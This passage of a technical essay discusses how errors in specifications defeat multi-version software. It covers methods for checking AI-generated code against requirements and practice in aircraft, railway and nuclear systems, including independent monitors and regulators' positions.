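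CONTRA, the method Fang and colleagues propose in that paper, tries to separate the two causes. It starts from a question, such as "Must the three readings be in a row?", and writes down two plausible answers. A model then writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and the system runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two programs in the first group agree on one output and at least two in the second agree on a different output. A single faulty program therefore can't cause the system to keep a question. With GPT-5.5, this method found 37% of the missing details, and half of its questions were about details that were missing.

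Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that finds inputs on which the candidate programs have different outputs, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. For the valve, it might ask whether the valve should open after 81, 79, 82, 83. An engineer can answer that without reading any code. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

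### Checking the specifications against each other

A project can also compare the documents before any generator has written a program. Lahiri describes a check in which a formula should accept every test in a suite as written and reject any test whose required output has been changed. The one-way valve formula, for example, never requires the valve to open, so it accepts both the test in which 81, 82, 83 opens the valve and the altered test in which the valve stays shut. Because it accepts the altered test, the formula must be too weak. When applied to published specifications that experts had labelled by hand, this kind of check found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications.

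Comparing a formula with prose is harder because no program can execute prose. To get around this, *Clover* (2023) takes a program, its formal annotations and its short English description, has a model regenerate one of them from another, and checks whether the result matches the original. According to Amster and colleagues, the comparison between annotations and English accepted all 60 correct examples in a single attempt, but rejected only 40% to 70% of the incorrect examples of each kind.

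Amster and colleagues' own tool, also called claimcheck, uses the same idea in two steps. One model translates the formal specification into English without access to the requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the specification removed the last one instead. The first model described the specification as keeping all elements except the last, which made the contradiction easy for the second model to detect. A proof checker could not have found the mistake, since all 182 faulty examples in this set came with programs that Dafny had verified.

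On those Dafny examples, the tool caught 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications. At these rates, a project with 10 badly translated clauses out of 200 would get about 25 warnings, of which 9 would be real, and checking them all would be manageable. But the examples were short textbook programs, and long specifications will probably be harder. The tool's advantage over showing one model both texts nearly disappeared with the strongest model tested, and an earlier study that Amster and colleagues cite found the direct comparison better.

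Checks of code against prose seem to be less reliable. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a correction. Running tests is better where they exist. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Amster and colleagues report that a model that judged specifications by reading them missed a quarter of the failures found by running them on test cases.

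### Errors on which every form agrees

None of these methods can find the wrong pressure limit. Two projects could have the same requirement, the same four specifications and the same four programs, but a vessel that is safe up to 80 bar in one and only up to 70 in the other. A check that uses only the documents and programs has the same input in both projects, so it must give the same result. This applies to back-to-back testing, Clover, claimcheck, proof checkers and any future method that uses no outside information.

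The benchmarks contain a small version of this problem. One class of examples that came with Clover weakens both the English description and the formal specification. Amster and colleagues excluded its 60 examples from their test because the two texts often still agree even though both are wrong. Another class makes the English description wrong but leaves the formal specification correct. A model given both texts missed about a quarter of these examples, and it could catch the rest only because the formal specification did not come from the faulty description.

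Questions to the customer help only if the customer knows the right answer, and in the experiments on clarification someone always does. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests agents that build whole programs, has a second AI agent play a client who knows the complete requirements, and a third agent reviews each reply for accuracy. In the valve project, the client who wrote 80 bar would presumably confirm it if asked. TiCoder would not ask about this case, because all the candidate programs behave the same at 75 bar.

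The information needed to detect a wrong number must come from outside the chain of documents, for example from the vessel's test certificate. A model might also flag the number if its general knowledge includes the usual limits for such vessels. These experiments do not measure how often that happens. They delete details, blur them or add contradictions, all of which leave some trace in the text, unlike a plausible wrong number. An experimenter could easily plant such numbers in requirements for well-known kinds of equipment and count how many the models flag.

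### Has correctness moved from the code to the specification?

In a June 2026 thread on a system safety mailing list, *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Derek Jones (2026) cited a project that had used AI to implement one 23,000-line specification in five programming languages. He concluded that the problem of correctness had "now shifted from the code to the specification". Steve Tockey (2026) replied that the problem had always been in the specification, because code can only be correct relative to a specification. He pointed out that many of the faults in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs concerned boundary cases that the specification had not mentioned.

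Knight and Leveson believed that none of their shared faults came from a gap in the specification. Those who disagree differ from them mainly on how much a specification should spell out. For example, forgetting that the angle formed by three points on a line can be 0 as well as 180 degrees is a programmer's mistake, but a sentence in the specification would have prevented it.

Tockey also expected AI models to repeat faults common in the human code they learned from. Jones replied that mixing programming languages and models, such as Chinese and American ones, would reduce the overlap in faults. The experiments with AI generators only partly support Jones, since mixing models reduced shared failures but left many.

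Jones said that correctness had depended on both the specification and the code, and that turning one into the other would become a much smaller problem if AI models kept improving. GPT-5.5's results are consistent with this, since it wrote correct programs from nearly all of *VeriContest*'s clear descriptions but asked about few of the details missing from *CONTRA*'s incomplete ones. However, nearly all the coincident failures in Ron and colleagues' missile-interceptor experiment came from one fault, a wrong calculation for a clear requirement, so the code was still a source of shared faults in mid-2026.

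Tockey thought the critical question was which form of specification is most likely to produce correct code. That is probably true for a single program, but a project that runs several versions also needs to know which forms lead to different mistakes.

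## Practice in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants

Companies that built multi-version systems seldom varied the form of the specification. They usually gave two teams the same document, and several reported that the second team helped them find faults in it. Protecting against a wrong requirement takes stronger measures, so some of these industries give the second channel a different job.

### Two teams and one specification

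The flight control system of the Boeing 737-300 is a typical case. According to a 1984 survey for NASA by Slivinski and colleagues, the Sperry Corporation had two separate teams program it from a common specification. One version performed all the functions and the other only the critical ones. Sperry regarded the risk of similar faults as practically eliminated, but Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment undermined that confidence.

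Sperry compared the two versions at only a few points during testing, because it feared that testing them against each other would make them less independent. Littlewood and Strigini agree that such comparisons reduce diversity, since the faults removed are mostly ones that the versions do not share. They think this loss of diversity will probably do no harm if the corrections are successful.

The Airbus A310, which entered service in 1983, has two versions of the software for its slats and flaps, the movable panels that increase a wing's lift at low speed. Simcox explains that separate teams programmed two different microprocessors. If the microprocessors' outputs differ, brakes freeze the panels in place, and the aircraft can still land. Both teams worked from one requirement specification. A central committee settled questions about its meaning and made sure the teams chose different solutions.

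The committee's second task is a practical example of the deliberate dependence between teams that Salako and Strigini analysed. The first task made the committee an influence on both versions, since any misreading it made would have reached both teams.

For two systems on the Boeing 757 and 767, the developers went further in making the versions different. Where one version looked up a value in a table, the other calculated it with a polynomial. They also rewrote logical conditions using De Morgan's theorem, by which "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)". The rewritten condition is true in the same cases as the original, so it preserves any mistake. Littlewood and Strigini describe such rewriting as a safeguard against faulty compilers, faulty processors and arithmetic precision problems. It does little to protect against misinterpreting the requirement, because nobody interprets the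 requirement a second time.

Separate teams have found faults in specifications. Ericsson used two teams for several railway systems, including an interlocking (equipment that prevents conflicting train movements) in Gothenburg. According to Slivinski and colleagues, the teams detected faults especially where the specification did not allow for unexpected situations. The developers of a shutdown system for the Halden research reactor in Norway encountered ambiguities in the specification, and both designs shared one error. These cases resemble the PODS experiment. Two teams are likely to fill a gap differently, which reveals it, but they have no reason to differ over a wrong number.

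The Space Shuttle's four identical main computers ran software from IBM. Rockwell, Draper Laboratory and Intermetrics developed a backup version of the critical functions, which ran on a fifth computer. Slivinski and colleagues report that having this backup led to the discovery of many software and requirement faults during development.

The backup also caused a problem in 1981, when the countdown for the first orbital flight stopped about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch because the backup was not synchronised with the main computers. Slivinski and colleagues point out that this fault would not have occurred without the backup, and they count it as a drawback of added complexity. Simcox traces it to the way the main software used its clocks at start-up and credits the backup with detecting it. Both accounts are reasonable, but the timing fault mattered only because the backup had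 to follow the main software.

### Four versions in the Airbus A320

The A310's slats and flaps can safely stop moving, but an aircraft's main flight controls cannot. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), who worked for the manufacturer Aérospatiale, explain that the A320's flight control system must produce no erroneous signals and remain available under all circumstances.

It meets both needs with pairs of programs. Simcox describes two types of computer with different microprocessors, each running two versions of the software, for four versions in all. Bishop explains that one program in each pair monitors the other. If their outputs differ by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down, and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. The system never has to determine which program is right.

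To avoid design errors on later aircraft, Airbus writes specifications in a formalised notation and generates code from them automatically. It also uses two dissimilar types of flight control computer, called primary and secondary, to tolerate errors that do occur. The two types may therefore share a specification or a code generator. If two versions of the software come from the same formal diagram, an error in that diagram will reach both, whichever processors they run on.

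### What the service record can show

By May 1985, according to Simcox, the A310's slats and flaps had never deployed erroneously in 750,000 flying hours. This record cannot show that the system met its target of less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. If the true rate were four per million hours, which is 4,000 times the target, the expected number of failures in that time would be three, and there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

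For the A320, the engineers left software failures out of their reliability calculation. The decision to use four versions did not depend on an estimate of how often they would fail together.

Individual failures in service are also hard to interpret. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) put a reactor shutdown system with two dissimilar versions into operation. Slivinski and colleagues report one software fault in service, a rounding error in one version. That version detected the error before the other did, so the other version was not needed to find it.

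Slivinski and colleagues found that, outside research projects, developers had not kept the data needed to measure the benefit of multiple versions. Claims of better reliability rested on the personal observations of engineers, some of whom worked for the companies that had sold the systems. These projects also varied several things at once, such as the team, the processor and the programming language. None of them compared two specification forms with everything else the same, so no one could isolate the effect of the form even with complete failure records.

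### Why the Boeing 777 has one program

Boeing originally planned separately written software for the three primary flight computers of its 777. *Computer With Wings* (The Seattle Times, 1995) reports that Boeing assigned this to three teams at the supplier GEC-Avionics. An unnamed source close to the supplier told the newspaper that the teams kept asking for clarifications of Boeing's specifications. This slowed development until Boeing decided to have one team write a single program for all three computers.

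Hill (1997), Boeing's former chief engineer for the 777's embedded software, gives a different explanation in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"*. Hill writes that Boeing originally planned to use three programming languages but, after long study, judged a common program in Ada to be the better choice, although the change increased its short-term costs. Hill also considers the newspaper's coverage of Boeing biased. In both accounts, Boeing gave up separate programs for reasons other than a loss of independence between the teams.

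If the newspaper's source was right, the questions at least revealed that the specification was unclear. Experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that AI generators are more likely to guess. The same specification might then cause less delay, but engineers would have to find its gaps by comparing the finished programs.

The finished Boeing 777 still has three flight computers with three computing lanes each, according to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001). FlightGlobal reports that the lanes in a computer have different microprocessors but perform identical calculations. Compiling one program for three processors protects against a faulty processor or compiler, much as the equivalent variants in *Galápagos* do. But a mistake in the program or its requirement would affect all nine lanes.

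A simpler path, which Boeing calls direct mode, bypasses these computers. Separate, mostly analogue electronics convert the pilot's control movements straight into commands for the control surfaces. The aircraft switches to this mode automatically if all three computers fail, and the pilot can also select it. A wrong requirement would probably not trigger the automatic switch, because the computers' outputs would match and the computers would appear healthy. The pilot would have to notice that the aircraft was behaving badly, a check that does not rely on the specification.

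### Keeping different specifications equivalent

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make specifications differ. Two specifications can express the same requirement in different notations. They can also state different properties that lead to the same behaviour; for example, one can give a condition on the result and the other a series of operations. Finally, they can require different behaviour. The four-form proposal combines the first two ways.

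They found no clear basis for believing that different notations improve reliability more than separate development alone does. The best evidence they cite that notation affects design is McVittie and colleagues' comparison of formal languages. Versions written from one of the specifications tended to share implementation details that versions from the others lacked, although the researchers could not identify a direct cause.

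Keeping the specifications equivalent is easiest for a simple protection system in which either channel can shut the plant down. It is harder for continuous control, where two correct versions must not disagree so often that the system treats their differences as failures, and the aircraft or machine must tolerate the jump when control passes from one version to the other. Each later change to the requirement must also be made in every specification without creating a new difference. Pierre Zuber, who worked on Westinghouse's automatic train protection for the São Paulo metro, told Slivinski and colleagues that maintaining more than one version was one of the two main obstacles to the method.

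Correct versions of a railway control system can disagree. Bishop describes an interlocking that must stop one of two trains and let the other pass. Either choice is safe, but the versions have to make the same one. With three trains and three versions, each version might let a different train through. Each train would then get two votes to stop, so voting on each signal separately would stop all three trains forever. The versions have to agree on the whole decision, so their specifications must include a common point at which they vote on it.

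Bishop nevertheless considers railway interlocking a good use of multiple versions. Its inputs are mostly yes-or-no values, its requirements are well established, and a second channel often has no practical alternative function to perform.

### A second channel with a different job

Giving the second channel a different function is called *functional diversity*. Bishop's examples from nuclear plants include shutdown rods, water containing boron (which absorbs neutrons) and concrete containment. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so the design needs no voting between the two systems.

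The relief valve can show why this may catch an error that four forms of one requirement cannot. Suppose that engineers calculated the limit of 80 bar from a drawing of the vessel. In a thin-walled cylinder of radius *r* and wall thickness *w*, a pressure *p* produces a stress in the wall of $s = pr/w$. If the steel can safely withstand 160 megapascals (MPa), the radius is 0.5 metres and the wall is 25 millimetres thick, the highest safe pressure is:

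$p_{\max} = \dfrac{s\,w}{r} = \dfrac{160 \times 0.025}{0.5} = 8 \text{ MPa} = 80 \text{ bar}$

But the manufacturer delivered a vessel with a wall only 18.75 millimetres thick, and the same formula gives a limit of 60 bar for that thickness. The upstream requirement and all four forms still contain the limit of 80 bar, so all four versions keep the valve shut at 70 bar.

Now suppose another engineer adds a monitor. Gauges on the wall measure how much the steel stretches, and a small program uses this to calculate the stress. If the stress exceeds 160 MPa, the monitor turns off the pump that feeds the vessel. The thin wall reaches this stress at 60 bar, so the monitor acts in time. Its designer did not need to know the thickness of the wall, so the error in the drawing could not affect the monitor.

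The monitor uses a measurement of the actual vessel, which a comparison of documents and programs does not. If the requirement is wrong in 0.1% of situations and the monitor fails in 1% of those, the valve controller and the monitor both fail with probability $0.001 \times 0.01$, or one in 100,000. Without the monitor, the probability of failure stays at one in 1,000 however many versions are built from the faulty requirement.

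Measuring a different quantity is not enough if the limit comes from the same source. A temperature monitor for a steam boiler would fail in the same way if its designer looked up the temperature of steam at 80 bar and used that as the limit. The stress monitor also shares some assumptions with the valve controller. Both rely on the figure of 160 MPa, so neither protects a vessel made of weaker steel, and both may miss a corroded weld some distance from the gauges.

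Both designs may lack protection against a danger that nobody thought of. For example, steam cooling in a closed vessel can leave a partial vacuum, and the pressure of the outside air may then crush the wall. Littlewood and Strigini note that even functionally diverse channels start from a common description of what should happen to the plant. Functional diversity makes the shared requirement shorter and easier to check by moving it closer to the original need, but some shared requirement always remains.

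A monitor based on a wrong assumption can also intervene when it should not. On several early flights of the 777, the flight computers shut off rudder control because the rudder appeared to have moved about two degrees further than commanded. A source on the programme told The Seattle Times that the programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex when the rudder moved. The engineers solved the problem by widening the range of readings the computers would accept. A wider range prevents false alarms, but it also lets larger real errors go unnoticed.

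Simplicity is a further advantage of a monitor. Littlewood and Strigini describe arrangements in which a sophisticated main program has a much simpler program as its checker. If the checker is simple enough, engineers may be able to argue that it probably contains no faults at all. Let *p* be the probability that the main program fails when the system has to respond, and *q* the probability that the checker contains any fault. A fault-free checker never fails, and a faulty one can at worst fail every time the main program does. If the two probabilities are independent, then:

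$P(\text{both fail}) \le p \times q$

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *q* at one in 100, the limit is one in 100,000. This calculation does not require an estimate of how often the two programs fail together, which is hard to know for two full versions. For the argument to hold, *q* must cover mistakes in the checker's requirement as well as in its code. An error that reaches both channels breaks the assumption of independence.

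A monitor is therefore a promising use for a formal specification and a proof checker. The condition "the pump is off whenever the stress exceeds 160 MPa" fits on one line, and an engineer can check it against the steel's certificate. If a proof showed that the monitor meets this condition, the main remaining doubts would be about the condition itself, the sensors and the hardware.

### What regulators asked for

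Regulators strongly influenced the use of multiple versions. Slivinski and colleagues report that certification authorities in England, France and Germany recommended considering "dissimilar monitoring" for the A310, because nobody was sure how to analyse the safety of a digital system. AECL's regulator made dissimilarity a central requirement. Ray Gilbert, an AECL engineer, did not think anyone would use it without such a requirement. He preferred to write one version, keep it as simple as possible and test it thoroughly.

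The amount of other work a second version could replace varied by project. For the 737-300, the authorities wanted more extensive testing only if the two channels were not evidently independent, so Sperry saved money. For the 757 and 767, they required extensive validation of each version anyway, which doubled Boeing's analysis work and made the system more expensive than a single version.

In 1992, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted a position on digital control systems for new reactors. A National Academies Press volume records that applicants had to show that their designs adequately addressed common-mode failures, in which several channels fail from one cause. The staff counted software design errors among the credible causes. The position concerned the defences of the whole plant, so an applicant could not assume that redundant hardware made identical software in every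 channel harmless.

Certification provides only limited assurance that a requirement is correct, because a team can follow a procedure and still implement the wrong limit. When the 777 entered service in 1995, Mike DeWalt, the Federal Aviation Administration's national software expert, told The Seattle Times that he could not say the software was safe, only that its development had followed the agency's procedures.

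Aviation engineers are now considering AI as part of the aircraft, which is different from using it to write the software. In May 2026, Traverse, one of the designers of Airbus's fly-by-wire system, gave a talk to dependability researchers titled *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026). He discussed an AI "virtual co-pilot" for rare situations, listed limitations as a safeguard, and raised the question of voting.

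The most relevant precedent for AI-written versions may be the 737-300, where testing was reduced because the versions were evidently independent. Sperry could cite two teams that worked separately. Two AI generators with overlapping training data would provide much weaker grounds for reducing testing, even if one worked from a formula and the other from prose.
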